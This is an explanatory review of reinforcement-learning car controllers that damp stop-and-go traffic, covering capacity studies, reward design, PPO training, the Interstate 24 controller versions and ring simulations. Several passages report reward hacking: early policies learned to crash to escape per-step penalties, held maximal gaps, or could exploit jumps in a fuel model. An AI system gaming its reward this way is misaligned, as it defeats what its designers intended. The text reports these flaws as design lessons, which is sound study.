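Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their current speeds. In a collision, a penalty of 50 replaces the whole sum.

The shapes of these functions affect what the policy learns. Kumar and colleagues built the gap term from a lognormal curve, which with their settings equals exp(−½ ln²(gap / desired gap)). A gap 20% longer than desired still scores 0.98, and one twice as long scores 0.79. The jerk term is much stricter near zero, where a jerk of one sixteenth of the maximum brings half the maximum penalty. The reward therefore penalizes an inexact gap less than a jerky ride, although the balance also depends on the weights, which they took from their earlier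 study of driving at traffic lights. None of the terms measures the traffic behind, so the reward does not directly encourage the policy to damp waves.

### Measuring flow and density in the simulation

For the fundamental diagram, Kumar and colleagues simulated a leader because the recorded ones did not cover every speed. The leader's speed varied randomly around a set value, which they moved between 0 and 90 km/h in steps of 5 km/h. The policy drove a first follower behind this leader, and that follower's track then served as the leader for the second, and so on down a line of 100 cars. A longer line made no appreciable difference.

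They measured flow and density with definitions that Leslie Edie proposed in 1963. On a diagram with time on one axis and position on the other, each car's path is a line. Edie's definitions use the total time that all cars spend inside a region of this diagram and the total distance they cover there. Density is the total time divided by the region's area, flow is the total distance divided by the area, and speed is flow divided by density. For example, suppose five cars each spend 5 seconds and cover 50 metres in a region of 200 metres by 5 seconds, which has an area of 1,000 metre-seconds. The density is 25/1,000 cars per metre, or 25 per kilometre. The flow is 250/1,000 cars per second, or 900 per hour, and the speed is 36 km/h.

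Kumar and colleagues used parallelograms of about this size with two sides sloping at the speed of a traffic wave, an approach that *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) also uses. Congestion travels backwards at this speed, so a region tilted this way is less likely to mix free and jammed traffic. Kumar and colleagues estimated the wave speed by eye from the diagram, at 18 km/h. If each standing car takes up 7 metres of road, the triangular diagram gives a wave speed of about 25 km/h for a time gap of 1 second and 13 km/h for 2 seconds, so a single slope cannot fit all their simulations equally well.

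### Capacity follows the chosen gap

In one set of simulations, all cars were RL vehicles with the same policy but different desired time gaps. Usually 60% of the cars had one gap, and 20% had each of the other two. The last column below shows what the headway formula predicts from the average time gap of each mix, with 7 metres per standing car and a speed of 35 km/h.

| Mix of time gaps | Critical density (vehicles/km) | Capacity (vehicles/h) | Headway formula |
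|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at 1 s, 20% at 1.5 s, 20% at 2 s | 51 | 1,773 | 1,780 |
| 20% at 1 s, 60% at 1.5 s, 20% at 2 s | 49 | 1,683 | 1,620 |
| About a third at each | 47 | 1,632 | 1,620 |
| 20% at 1 s, 20% at 1.5 s, 60% at 2 s | 43 | 1,508 | 1,490 |

The speed of 35 km/h comes from dividing capacity by critical density, which gives between 34 and 35 km/h in every row. In a triangular diagram, flow would peak at the free speed of 90 km/h, and the first mix would carry about 2,280 vehicles per hour. The peak in these results is lower, probably in part because the leader keeps changing speed, so the followers seldom settle at their steady gap when traffic is fast. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing mixes, but not for estimating the capacity of a motorway lane.

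The results largely confirm the formula, which predicts all four capacities to within 4%, even though a neural network chose every acceleration. The second and third rows have the same average time gap to within a hundredth of a second, but their capacities differ by 51 vehicles per hour. This difference gives a rough idea of how much capacity can vary for reasons other than the average gap.

### Replacing human drivers with RL vehicles

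In another set of simulations, Kumar and colleagues mixed RL vehicles with human drivers, modeled with the IDM, and kept the time gap at 1.5 seconds. The next table compares their results with the capacities calculated by averaging the headways of all-RL and all-human traffic.

| RL vehicles | Critical density (vehicles/km) | Capacity (vehicles/h) | Gain | Average of headways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
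| 0% | 45 | 1,596 | – | – |
| 25% | 45 | 1,609 | 0.8% | 1,624 |
| 50% | 46 | 1,614 | 1.1% | 1,654 |
| 75% | 47 | 1,632 | 2.3% | 1,684 |
| 100% | 50 | 1,716 | 7.5% | – |

With 50% RL vehicles, the simulation gained 18 vehicles per hour, less than a third of the 58 that averaging predicts. More than two thirds of the total gain came from replacing the last quarter of human drivers. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the variable behaviour of human drivers, but this is not fully convincing because the IDM that models them is a fixed formula without randomness. RL vehicles may instead save space only when they follow other RL vehicles. At 50% penetration in random order, a quarter of all cars are RL vehicles behind other RL vehicles, and averaging over pairs gives 1,624 vehicles per hour. At 75%, it gives 1,661. Both figures are closer to the simulation but still too high.

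The partial gains may also be too small to measure. Capacity rose by 36 vehicles per hour from 0% to 75% RL vehicles, but it differed by 51 between two mixes with the same average time gap. Kumar and colleagues report one capacity for each mix, without a range from repeated simulations. The 7.5% gain at full penetration is clearer. It amounts to about 2 metres of road per car, because at the critical density each IDM driver takes up 22 metres and each RL vehicle takes up 20.

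This 7.5% gain may not carry over to a real road because it depends on choices made in the simulation. The designers chose the desired gap and rewarded the policy for keeping it. Moving from a mix with mostly 2-second gaps to one with mostly 1-second gaps raised capacity by 18%, more than twice as much as replacing every human driver with an RL vehicle at the same gap. The result also depends on which human drivers the RL vehicles replace. Jang and colleagues simulated IDM drivers for Interstate 24 who keep a 1.24-second gap. At the same speed, each of these drivers would take up about 19 metres, a metre less than the RL vehicle, so replacing them with RL vehicles would lower capacity.

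All 100 cars in each line followed one simulated leader, which Kumar and colleagues name as a limitation. The simulation had one type of vehicle and one lane, so no car could cut into a gap.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the fuel use of an RL vehicle and an IDM driver behind the same leader, reusing the 403 recorded leaders kept for testing. They estimated fuel use with a standard engine-power model. Above 50 km/h the RL vehicle travelled about 29% further per unit of fuel, and below 50 km/h about 2% further. The IDM driver spent more of the time accelerating, especially at higher speeds. The comparison leaves out the cars behind the RL vehicle. They did not compare the RL vehicle with the real drivers in the recordings, because errors in positions read from video make human acceleration look rougher than it is.

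They conclude that RL vehicles improve capacity and fuel use without compromising safety. Training penalized the policy for collisions and short times to collision, but the results cover flow and fuel and include no count of near-collisions at the shorter gaps.

### Capacities measured on production cars

Shi and Li (2021), in *Constructing a fundamental diagram for traffic flow with automated vehicles*, measured how closely real automated cars follow other cars. At night, on a nearly empty four-lane road in Florida, an Audi with ordinary cruise control led two Lincoln sedans using adaptive cruise control (ACC). In other tests, one Lincoln followed the other. The leader held a speed for 30 seconds, slowed by 2 to 10 miles per hour for another 30 seconds and then sped up again. Shi and Li ran 240 tests at speeds between 25 and 55 miles per hour, with 60 tests at each of the four following-distance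 settings. They recorded the cars' positions by satellite. For human drivers, they used vehicle tracks filmed from a helicopter above Interstate 75.

Makridis, Kouvelas and Laval (2024), in *Platoon Fundamental Diagram estimation can be Markovian*, combined data from nine earlier test campaigns in which ACC cars drove in lines of 2 to 11 vehicles. Ten times a second, they calculated density as the number of cars divided by the length of the line, and flow as density times average speed. They then averaged the flows measured at nearly the same density. Their data cover 845 km of driving with ACC but only 38 km with human drivers.

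In both studies a triangle fits the automated cars, and its congested side makes it possible to work out the time gap. The wave speed is (l + s₀)/T and the jam density is 1/(l + s₀), so their product is 1/T. The time gaps in this table come from that product:

| Cars | Capacity (vehicles/h) | Wave speed (km/h) | Implied time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Li, shortest ACC setting | 2,900 | 61 | 0.7 s |
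| Shi and Li, second setting | 2,250 | 47 | 1.0 s |
| Shi and Li, third setting | 1,850 | 28 | 1.5 s |
| Shi and Li, longest ACC setting | 1,500 | 20 | 2.0 s |
| Shi and Li, human drivers | 2,000 | 31 | 1.3 s |
| Makridis and colleagues, shortest ACC setting | 2,680 | 32 | 1.1 s |
| Makridis and colleagues, longest ACC setting | 1,420 | 16 | 2.2 s |

The human drivers fall between the shortest and longest ACC settings, so ACC can raise or lower capacity depending on which setting the driver chooses. The same is true of RL vehicles if their designers choose a similar range of gaps. Shi and Li also analysed another team's tests of ACC cars and found capacities of 2,550 at the short setting and 1,480 at the long one.

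The human capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour is for a road with a free speed of about 70 km/h, while the ACC capacities fit a free speed of roughly 90 km/h, so the two are not quite comparable. At 90 km/h, the triangle for human drivers gives about 2,150. Shi and Li also derived a formula for mixed traffic, equivalent to averaging the headways, in which the shares of road space that each kind of car takes up must add to 100%. At 90 km/h, a lane with half its cars on the shortest Lincoln setting would carry about 2,480 vehicles per hour, 16% more than human drivers alone. With half on the longest setting, it would carry about 1,760, or 18% less.

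The triangles are least reliable near a standstill. Shi and Li never tested below 25 miles per hour, so their jam densities come from extending a straight line far beyond the data. For the other team's ACC cars, the line explains only 10% of the variation in flow at the short setting and 22% at the long one.

The shortest settings give high capacity but reduce safety. In a triangular diagram, each car repeats its leader's speed change roughly T seconds later, so a short time gap means fast waves and little time to react. Makridis and colleagues call wave speeds above 30 km/h a safety concern. They also stress that capacities from these tests assume uniform driving, which does not occur on real roads. In their data, flow at the same density differed between lines of cars that were speeding up and lines that were slowing down, and the flow in steady driving was in between. *Stochastic and Dynamic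 Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes the usual path as an elliptical loop around the steady line, an effect known as hysteresis. A lane recovering from a slowdown can therefore carry less traffic than its steady gaps suggest.

Cars that communicate might achieve higher flows. Makridis and colleagues found flows of around 4,000 vehicles per hour in a test with five cars that exchanged data by radio, but from only 29 km of driving. *The fundamental diagram of autonomous vehicles* (Makridis, El-Baklish and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, also applies the method to mixed traffic on public roads, using data from NGSIM and Interstate 24.

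A triangular fundamental diagram fits human drivers poorly because theirs has a wide, rounded top. In a study by Makridis and colleagues, human drivers above 50 km/h kept distances similar to ACC on its longest setting, while below 30 km/h they followed about as closely as ACC on its shortest. An automated car with a fixed time gap can therefore increase capacity in fast traffic and reduce it in a jam.

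### The effect reverses with speed

Lyu and colleagues found the same reversal in much more data. They cut recordings of automated and human-driven cars into about 10.7 million four-second pieces and fitted the IDM's parameters to each. These are measured automated vehicles, among them test cars from Waymo and Lyft and production cars with ACC. They are not necessarily RL vehicles, and the findings describe how automated cars have driven rather than what a trained policy could do. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the fitted values were:

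| Follower and leader | Time gap T | Standstill gap s₀ | Strongest acceleration a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behind human | 1.35 s | 2.4 m | 0.82 m/s² |
| Human behind automated | 1.01 s | 0.4 m | 1.43 m/s² |
| Automated behind human | 1.99 s | 2.4 m | 0.58 m/s² |
| Automated behind automated | 1.43 s | 4.9 m | 0.38 m/s² |

Because of these differences, Lyu and colleagues average headways over pairs of cars. They trained a second network to supply realistic IDM parameters for a given speed and type of pair, then calculated the steady flow at three speeds. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers, so a fully automated lane carried less traffic than a fully human-driven one. Some mixed lanes carried even less, because automated cars left especially long gaps behind human drivers. At 20 and 30 m/s, automated cars kept shorter headways than human drivers, and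 flow rose with the share of automated cars.

Part of this reversal may come from where the cars drove. Lyu and colleagues point out that fast automated cars in their data drove mainly on highways, so the short headways at high speed may partly reflect highway driving in general. Consistent with this, the fitted free speeds average 105 km/h for automated cars following automated cars and 49 km/h for human drivers following automated cars, which suggests that many of the latter recordings come from city streets.

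Flow also depends on the order of the cars. Lyu and colleagues measure this order by a clustering intensity, which is 0 when the order is random and approaches 1 when cars of the same type drive in long groups. With half the cars automated, the share of automated cars that follow a human driver is 50% in random order and 20% at an intensity of 0.6. At 20 and 30 m/s, clustering generally raises flow, because more automated cars follow each other at short gaps. At 10 m/s, it recovers part of the flow lost by mixing automated and human-driven cars.

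On a simulated ring road, lanes with many automated cars reached a higher peak flow when Lyu and colleagues used the parameters for 20 or 30 m/s. But in slow, congested traffic, a lane of only automated cars had the lowest flow in all three cases. The automated cars they measured would therefore add capacity mainly when traffic is still moving well, and would reduce flow in queues.

### Closer groups, stronger waves

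Clustering also strengthens the amplification of speed disturbances, which depends on the product of the gains of the cars in the line. Most individual cars had a gain close to 1. At 10 m/s, 57% to 67% of the simulated followers, depending on the type of pair, amplified some slow oscillation, but 90% had a highest gain below about 1.07. At 30 m/s, only 14% to 24% amplified any oscillation. Automated followers amplified oscillations more often than human ones at both 20 and 30 m/s. Their low fitted accelerations are a plausible cause, since a smaller acceleration parameter *a* makes IDM traffic less stable.

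Lyu and colleagues then multiplied the gains along lines of 100 cars, using 100 random versions of each mix. In the worst mixes, the head-to-tail gain that only 5% of versions exceeded was about 3.5 at 10 m/s and 1.4 at 20 m/s. It stayed below 1.05 at 30 m/s. The worst mixes generally had many automated cars in groups. Alternating the two types of car interrupted the build-up because the types amplify partly different frequencies.

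The same mixes lost flow more sharply once density passed the critical value. Bands of slow traffic then formed on the ring and kept travelling backwards. In three example simulations with the 20 m/s parameters, these bands became longer and more continuous as the share of automated cars rose from 20% to 50% and 80%. Clustering also increased and density differed, so the effects of the three factors cannot be separated. Lyu and colleagues conclude that grouping automated cars, for example in a lane of their own, improves traffic only if those cars are string stable at the speeds they drive there.

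They also argue that designers should improve how an automated car responds to speed changes rather than lengthen its gap, because a longer gap lowers capacity and doesn't necessarily remove the amplification. This is possible for small disturbances. At 10 m/s, the fastest oscillations that their lines of cars amplified take about a minute per cycle. If the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s each way, a car that halves the swing must let its gap vary by at least 4.5 metres each way, which fits into a normal gap of about 14 metres. If the leader's speed swings by 3 m/s, the gap must vary by at least 13.6 metres each way, so the car needs a longer average gap, which lowers capacity somewhat.

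## How a wave-damping driving policy is trained

An RL vehicle's observations, controls and reward determine whether it learns to open a gap before a slowdown and close it afterwards. The Interstate 24 project went through five versions of these choices before its cars drove on the highway in 2022. In simulation, vehicles trained with the early versions crashed, stopped or saved only their own fuel.

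### What the policy observes and controls

Before the project turned to ACC settings, it trained a policy that commands acceleration directly. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the full training method. The policy observes the car's own speed now and over the last half second, the leader's speed and the gap, which the radar and cameras of most recent cars can supply. It observes no other vehicle, and the RL vehicles do not communicate with each other.

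From local measurements alone, the policy can detect a slowdown only when the car ahead brakes. It therefore also receives target speeds for its current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 km ahead. A program on the central server, the speed planner, computes these targets from average speeds that the traffic-information company INRIX reports for road segments about half a mile long. The planner fills in the speeds between segments and smooths the result. It comes from *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Fu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2023), which splits the task into an upper layer that proposes speeds and a lower layer that keeps safe gaps. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats such target speeds as a variable speed limit that travels with the cars.

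The INRIX data arrive about three minutes old. A wave moving at 15 km/h travels 750 metres in that time, roughly one segment, so the planner cannot locate it precisely. Lichtlé and colleagues warn that driving at exactly the target speed does not guarantee smooth traffic or reasonable gaps. They give the policy the targets as a hint about where congestion may begin. In their simulated drive with the most waves, the policy raised the fuel economy of all vehicles by 20.0% with the planner and by 16.9% without it, so most of the gain came from the car's own measurements.

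### One training drive

In each training drive, the first car replays a random 50-second piece of a recorded drive on Interstate 24, the RL vehicle follows it, and 24 IDM drivers follow the RL vehicle. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on only four recordings, each 8 to 20 minutes long. They chose recordings with many waves because free-flowing traffic has none to smooth.

The simulator moves the cars forward ten times a second, but the policy picks a new acceleration only once a second. A drive therefore contains 50 decisions instead of 500, which makes it easier for the algorithm to connect a decision with its later effects. The discount factor is 0.999, so even the last reward of a drive counts for 95% of its value.

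A 50-second drive is just long enough for the RL vehicle to affect the fuel use of all 24 followers. At 10 m/s, a speed change takes about 1.4 seconds to pass from one vehicle to the next, so it reaches the last follower after about 34 seconds. Only what the RL vehicle does in the first 16 seconds can affect all of them before the drive ends.

### How proximal policy optimisation updates the network

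The policy is a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, which amounts to about 13,500 adjustable numbers. During training it does not output one fixed acceleration. It outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws the acceleration from that curve. If a draw of slightly harder braking leads to a better result than usual, the algorithm shifts the curve towards harder braking in similar situations. Policy gradient methods do this with the rule

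change in θ = α × average of [∇ log π(a|s) × G]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after observation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. G is the discounted reward from that moment to the end of the drive, and α sets the size of the step.

G alone is a noisy training signal, because a drive through a severe wave scores badly whatever the policy does. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm replaces G with the advantage A, which is the actual result minus this estimate. Lichtlé and colleagues give the value network information that a real car would never have, including which part of which recording is playing, how far the drive has progressed, and the distance and fuel so far. The car can drive without this information because it runs only the policy.

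Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the project used for all its RL controllers, also limits how far one batch of drives can change the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that drove. PPO maximises the average of

the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A

where clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. Making it 10% more likely raises its contribution from 2 to 2.2, and making it 20% more likely raises it to 2.4. Any further increase adds nothing, so the algorithm has no incentive to overreact to a lucky drive. The limits 0.8 and 1.2 are the defaults in Stable Baselines 3, the software library that Lichtlé and colleagues used.

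Each round of training collects 9,000 decisions, and the algorithm goes through them five times in groups of 3,000. It then discards them and collects new ones with the updated policy. The 2,500 rounds took about six hours on 90 processors and covered several months of simulated driving. Training can get stuck at a poor policy that no small change improves, so the team repeated each experiment with four to eight random starting points.

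### Five versions of the Interstate 24 controller

Jang and colleagues list the reward of each version and what went wrong with it. In the table, E is the RL vehicle's rate of fuel use, ΣE is the total for the RL vehicle and the human drivers behind it, and n is the number of vehicles in that total. The RL vehicle's speed is v, its acceleration is a, its gap is h, and the planner's target speed is v_sp. P is 1 when the gap is outside an allowed range and 0 otherwise. The weights c₀ to c₄ differ between versions.

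| Version | The policy sets | Reward at each step | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceleration | −c₀E − c₁a² | Own speed, leader's speed, gap |
| 2 | Acceleration | 1 − c₀E − c₁a² − c₂P | Limits of the allowed gap range |
| 3 | Acceleration | 1 − c₀ΣE − c₁a² − c₂P | Leader's recent speeds |
| 4 | Acceleration | 1 − c₀ΣE − c₁a² − c₂P − c₃h | Planner's target speed |
| 5 | ACC speed and gap settings | 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_sp)² − (c₃/n)ΣE − c₄P | ACC settings, no gap or leader's speed |

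In version 1, no term of the reward is positive, so every additional step of driving lowers the total, and a crash prevents further penalties. If each step subtracts 0.1, a car that crashes after 10 steps scores −1, while a car that drives safely for 50 steps scores −5. The simulated cars therefore learned to crash. They also opened very large gaps, which scored well under the fuel model.

Version 2 of the reward added 1 point for every step, to encourage the car to keep driving, and a penalty for gaps outside the allowed range. The extra point removes the incentive to crash only if the penalties in a typical step add up to less than 1. The cars still crashed and left large gaps, and most of the policies made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the RL vehicle but not for the traffic as a whole. The reward counted only the RL vehicle's fuel and did not change when the drivers behind it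 braked and sped up again.

In version 3, Jang and colleagues replaced the RL vehicle's fuel use in the reward with that of all 25 vehicles. The crashes stopped, and the RL vehicles no longer kept coming to a standstill. Fuel economy rose by 20% for the whole line and by 27% for the RL vehicles. Counting the followers' fuel use probably explains much of the improvement, but Jang and colleagues also made the training drives longer and gave the policy the leader's recent speeds. The longer drives complement the new fuel term because a follower far back saves fuel only after some delay.

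Version 3 had a new flaw: the policy always kept the largest gap that the rules allowed, because a larger gap can absorb more of a wave and training did not penalize gaps within the allowed range. Version 4 added a small penalty proportional to the gap. The gaps became reasonable, and the saving for the whole line rose to 23%. The shorter gaps may not have caused this increase, since version 4 was also the first to receive the planner's target speed.

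Version 5 went onto the highway. Only a few of the project's cars accepted acceleration commands, but the project could control nearly 100 through their adaptive cruise control (ACC). To make the policy work on as many types of car as possible, Jang and colleagues removed the leader's speed and the gap from its inputs and left only a flag for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. The car's own ACC still measured the gap and kept the distance. In simulation, the saving for the whole line stayed at 23%.

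The policy for speeds below 60 miles per hour also received the car's last 10 speeds, last 10 requested speeds and last 5 accelerations. These histories probably make up for some of the missing information. For example, if the car is slower than the requested speed, the ACC is likely to be following another vehicle. Past requests also show which changes the car has yet to make.

### The final reward, term by term

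Each term of the version 5 reward counteracts a particular kind of bad driving:

- The constant 1 makes each further step worth something, so ending a drive early has a cost.
- The term c₁a² penalizes acceleration and braking, for comfort and because speed changes burn fuel. Because of the square, one change of 2 m/s² costs as much as four of 1 m/s².
- The term c₂(v − v_sp)² keeps the car near the planner's target speed. Small deviations cost little, which leaves room to correct for old data.
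- The term (c₃/n)ΣE is the average fuel use of the RL vehicle and its followers. With 24 followers, the RL vehicle's own fuel makes up only one twenty-fifth of it. A policy that burns 10% more in its own car gains on this term if it saves each similar car behind it 1%.
- The term c₄P penalizes gaps outside the allowed range, which would trigger an override.

Jang and colleagues wanted to improve fuel economy over the whole drive. They rewarded low fuel use at every step because a single reward at the end would give little information about which of many decisions helped. On its own, the fuel reward would favour a parked car, and the speed and gap terms are there partly to prevent that.

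A policy can also exploit the fuel model. In an accurate model of one car, fuel use jumps at each gear shift, and the policy can save fuel by varying its speed around those jumps. This would be useless in traffic with many kinds of cars. The project therefore fitted smooth polynomials that average out the jumps, so that driving at a constant speed uses the least fuel over a given distance.

Lichtlé and colleagues' reward for the acceleration controller resembles version 4. With the published weights, it subtracts 0.06 times the average fuel use, 0.02 times the squared acceleration, 0.005 times the time gap in seconds, and 0.6 for leaving the allowed range. One more second of time gap therefore lowers the reward as much as an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which mildly encourages closer following. Leaving the range lowers it as much as 30 steps at 1 m/s². This reward has no constant 1 and doesn't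 need one, because the failsafe prevents collisions. Every drive therefore lasts for all 50 decisions, and a constant would add the same amount to every policy's score.

### What the safety layer overrides

The hand-written rules that override the acceleration policy form a safety layer. The lower limit on the gap, in metres and with speeds in m/s, is

h_min = 6 × [v × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead]

When the gap to the car ahead is at or below a minimum, the failsafe brakes at 3 m/s², the strongest braking the policy could command. The minimum gap leaves at least 6 seconds to a collision, calculated as if the RL vehicle were driving slightly faster than it is. If the calculation used the vehicle's actual speed, the minimum would be zero whenever both cars had the same speed, and a gap of 1 metre at 30 m/s would count as safe. When the gap exceeds the upper limit of 120 metres or 6 seconds, the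 gap-closing rule accelerates the vehicle at 1.5 m/s².

The next table gives these limits for a leader at the same speed, alongside the steady gap of the Interstate 24 drivers that Jang and colleagues simulated.

| Speed (m/s) | Human driver's steady gap (m) | Failsafe brakes at or below (m) | Gap closing starts at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.2 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 14 | 120 |
| 20 | 28.4 | 22 | 120 |
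| 25 | 38.4 | 26 | 150 |

In slow traffic, the failsafe keeps the RL vehicle about as far back as a human driver or further, and each metre per second of closing speed adds 6 metres. The policy can therefore damp slow waves only by following at a longer distance than people do. Lichtlé and colleagues found that traffic saved more fuel as they raised the maximum allowed gap, but throughput usually fell.

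An override can itself disturb traffic, since it can apply full braking, which a wave-damping car should avoid. The reward therefore penalizes every step at which an override takes effect, and the policy receives both limits as inputs so that it can avoid reaching them.

In version 5, the ACC replaces most of this layer. The policy cannot choose a time gap shorter than 1.2 seconds, the ACC's closest setting, and it can open a gap longer than 2 seconds, the widest setting, only by requesting a lower speed than the leader's. After test drivers complained, Jang and colleagues also clipped the requested speed, first to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second, then to between 20 and 73 miles per hour.

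When the car has averaged less than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), these limits let the policy change only the gap setting. The upper limit is then below 20 mph, and the final rule raises every speed request to 20. In the slow part of a stop-and-go wave, version 5 therefore drives much like an ordinary ACC, and nearly all its damping has to come from how it approaches and leaves the wave.

### Rewards that leave out the cars behind

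Most reward functions for learned driving depend only on what happens to the automated car itself. Kumar and colleagues' reward, for example, has terms for gap, jerk and fuel. A more recent example is *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained one policy to choose a lane every 2 seconds and another to set the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The acceleration policy is rewarded for driving close to the speed limit and penalized for collisions (100 points) and for accelerating or braking harder than 4 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² is not penalized, although it can start a wave in dense traffic. Fang and colleagues evaluated the car's own speed, smoothness, lane changes and collisions, so their results do not show whether the traffic behind it got better or worse.

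A reward can also benefit the drivers behind a car without using any data about them. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained a car to follow recorded drivers from congested German highways. Their reward penalized short headways, low speed, approaching a car ahead that was already close, and, with four times the weight of the other terms, squared acceleration. The low-speed penalty keeps the car from avoiding braking by always crawling, which would make it a moving bottleneck. In simulation, the car's speed varied 54% less than a human driver's in the same place, and the speeds of the eight human drivers behind it varied 8% to 28% less. Jiang and colleagues call this driving slightly altruistic.

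Despite their result, there is still reason to include followers in the reward. Versions 1 and 2 of the Interstate 24 controller also penalized squared acceleration but did not help the traffic behind. Designers who use such a penalty have to guess the weight at which followers benefit, whereas a reward that includes the followers' fuel use measures the benefit directly.

The interests of the automated car and its followers can also conflict. *Adaptive Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Considering Human Behavioral Diversity* (2022) compares two strategies for an automated car with a human driver behind it, across many simulated driving styles. On average, the strategy that takes the follower into account raised the automated car's energy use by 5% and cut the follower's by 15%, so the pair used 4.4% less. A controller designed to minimize only the automated car's energy use would therefore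 not use this strategy. Depending on the human driver, the change in the pair's energy use ranged from a 14.4% decrease to a 4.9% increase.

### Learning from an expert controller

Imitation learning avoids reward design by training a network to copy the commands of a controller that already works, called the expert. The project used this to remove the need for live traffic data. Its expert receives traffic information from the road ahead, while the imitator observes only its own car and the one in front. Jang and colleagues report that, over ten simulated scenarios, the expert saved an average of 16.57% of energy and the imitator 14.50%, about seven eighths as much. The project did not use the imitator in the highway test.

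*Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen, 2022) describes training a policy to copy the accelerations of an expert, FollowerStopper with its desired speed set to the speed of the traffic downstream. The policy isn't given that speed. Instead, it has a memory of five earlier observations, taken 2 seconds apart, because a leader that repeatedly speeds up and slows down provides some information about the traffic further ahead.

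When an imitator learns only from recorded examples, a small error can put it in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow, and its errors build up. To counter this, Kreidieh and colleagues used an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). They began with 30,000 examples of the expert's driving. After each of 100 rounds of training, the imitator drove, the expert supplied the acceleration it would have chosen in each situation, and the researchers added 7,500 of these new examples to the data.

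The first imitators fell too far behind their leaders, much like version 3 of the RL controller, because the training data from their expert, FollowerStopper, included no examples of closing a long gap. Kreidieh and colleagues changed the expert so that, when the gap exceeds the distance at which it normally drives at the desired speed, it adds 0.001 times the square of the excess to that speed. An excess of 50 metres makes it drive 2.5 m/s faster. In simulation, the final imitator achieved 34.4 miles per gallon, compared with 34.5 for the expert and 29.6 for human drivers alone.

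Imitation trains the network to match the expert's commands, so unlike reinforcement learning, it does not favour a better strategy than the expert's. Imitation is most useful when engineers already have a good controller that needs information or computing power the car lacks.

### A manager policy and a worker policy

Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses the delay between an action and its effect. An RL vehicle may need hundreds of time steps to change the traffic behind it noticeably, and by then the algorithm can hardly tell which action was responsible. Jang and colleagues describe an alternative in which two policies share the work. A manager sets a goal, here a desired change in speed, and holds it for a fixed number of steps. A worker then chooses the accelerations. The worker's reward at each step is

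−| v_t + g_t − v_{t+1} |

where g_t is the goal, v_t the current speed and v_{t+1} the next speed. The worker scores best when the speed changes by exactly the amount the manager asked for, and it learns quickly because it gets this feedback at every step. The manager receives the reward for the traffic as a whole. It makes far fewer decisions, so its search for a strategy is shorter.

In simulations of a ring and of a road with a slow section at its end, this method learned to leave gaps that kept stop-and-go waves from spreading. On the highway, the project used a different system that also had layers, and reinforcement learning trained only the middle one, between the speed planner and the adaptive cruise control.

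## What simulations on rings and single lanes show

A policy's score depends partly on the simulated road used to test it. A car that removes every wave from a ring may achieve much less on a straight lane, where it meets each wave only once. Researchers have mainly used closed rings, open single lanes, and trajectory replay, in which the first car repeats a recorded drive and simulated cars follow it.

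### The Flow framework

Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) describe Flow, software that connects reinforcement learning to a traffic simulator, usually SUMO, an open-source program that moves each vehicle individually. Flow splits a traffic problem into modules, such as the road network, the vehicles, their control laws, their starting positions and the measures of success. Researchers can change one module and keep the rest, so they can test a learned policy and a hand-written controller in the same traffic. According to Jang and colleagues, Flow's ready-made roads include a ring, a figure eight, a merge, a bottleneck and a street grid.

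A small neural network that observed only part of the traffic eliminated stop-and-go waves on a single lane. Hand-written controllers worked very well in the conditions they were designed for but poorly in others, according to Jang and colleagues. The networks stabilised traffic on rings at various densities, including some outside their training range.

Some early results relied on information that no real car has. According to Jiang and colleagues, a policy in Cathy Wu's 2018 doctoral thesis received the position and speed of every car on the ring, and its reward was the sum of their speeds. Also in 2018, Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen showed that a low share of RL vehicles could strongly damp waves on closed and open single lanes.

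Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023), in *EnduRL*, ran a policy of the Flow type, which observes only its own car and its leader, on a ring with 22 cars at 81 cars per kilometre. With IDM drivers alone, waves formed and the average speed was 3.58 m/s. With one automated car, the results were:

| Controller | Time to stabilise the ring | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy of the Flow type | 74 s | 5.25 m/s |
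| FollowerStopper | 108 s | 5.20 m/s |
| PI with saturation | 119 s | 5.33 m/s |

The speeds are so similar because the density of cars on the ring limits how fast they can go. At this density, 5-metre cars have gaps of about 7.3 metres. These IDM drivers keep a gap of 2 metres plus one second of travel, so they would drive steadily at about 5.3 m/s. One car can hardly do better than recover the speed lost to the waves. All three controllers recovered nearly all of it, and the learned policy did so soonest.

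### One real car among twenty

Stern and colleagues had already shown with real cars that a hand-written controller can calm traffic on a ring. A person steered the automated car while the controller set its speed. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, describes one run in which a wave had settled into a regular cycle of braking and accelerating after about 90 seconds. The wave disappeared soon after the controller took over.

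In their review, Jang and colleagues report that FollowerStopper reduced speed variance by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40% in these tests, and that it also reduced heavy braking.

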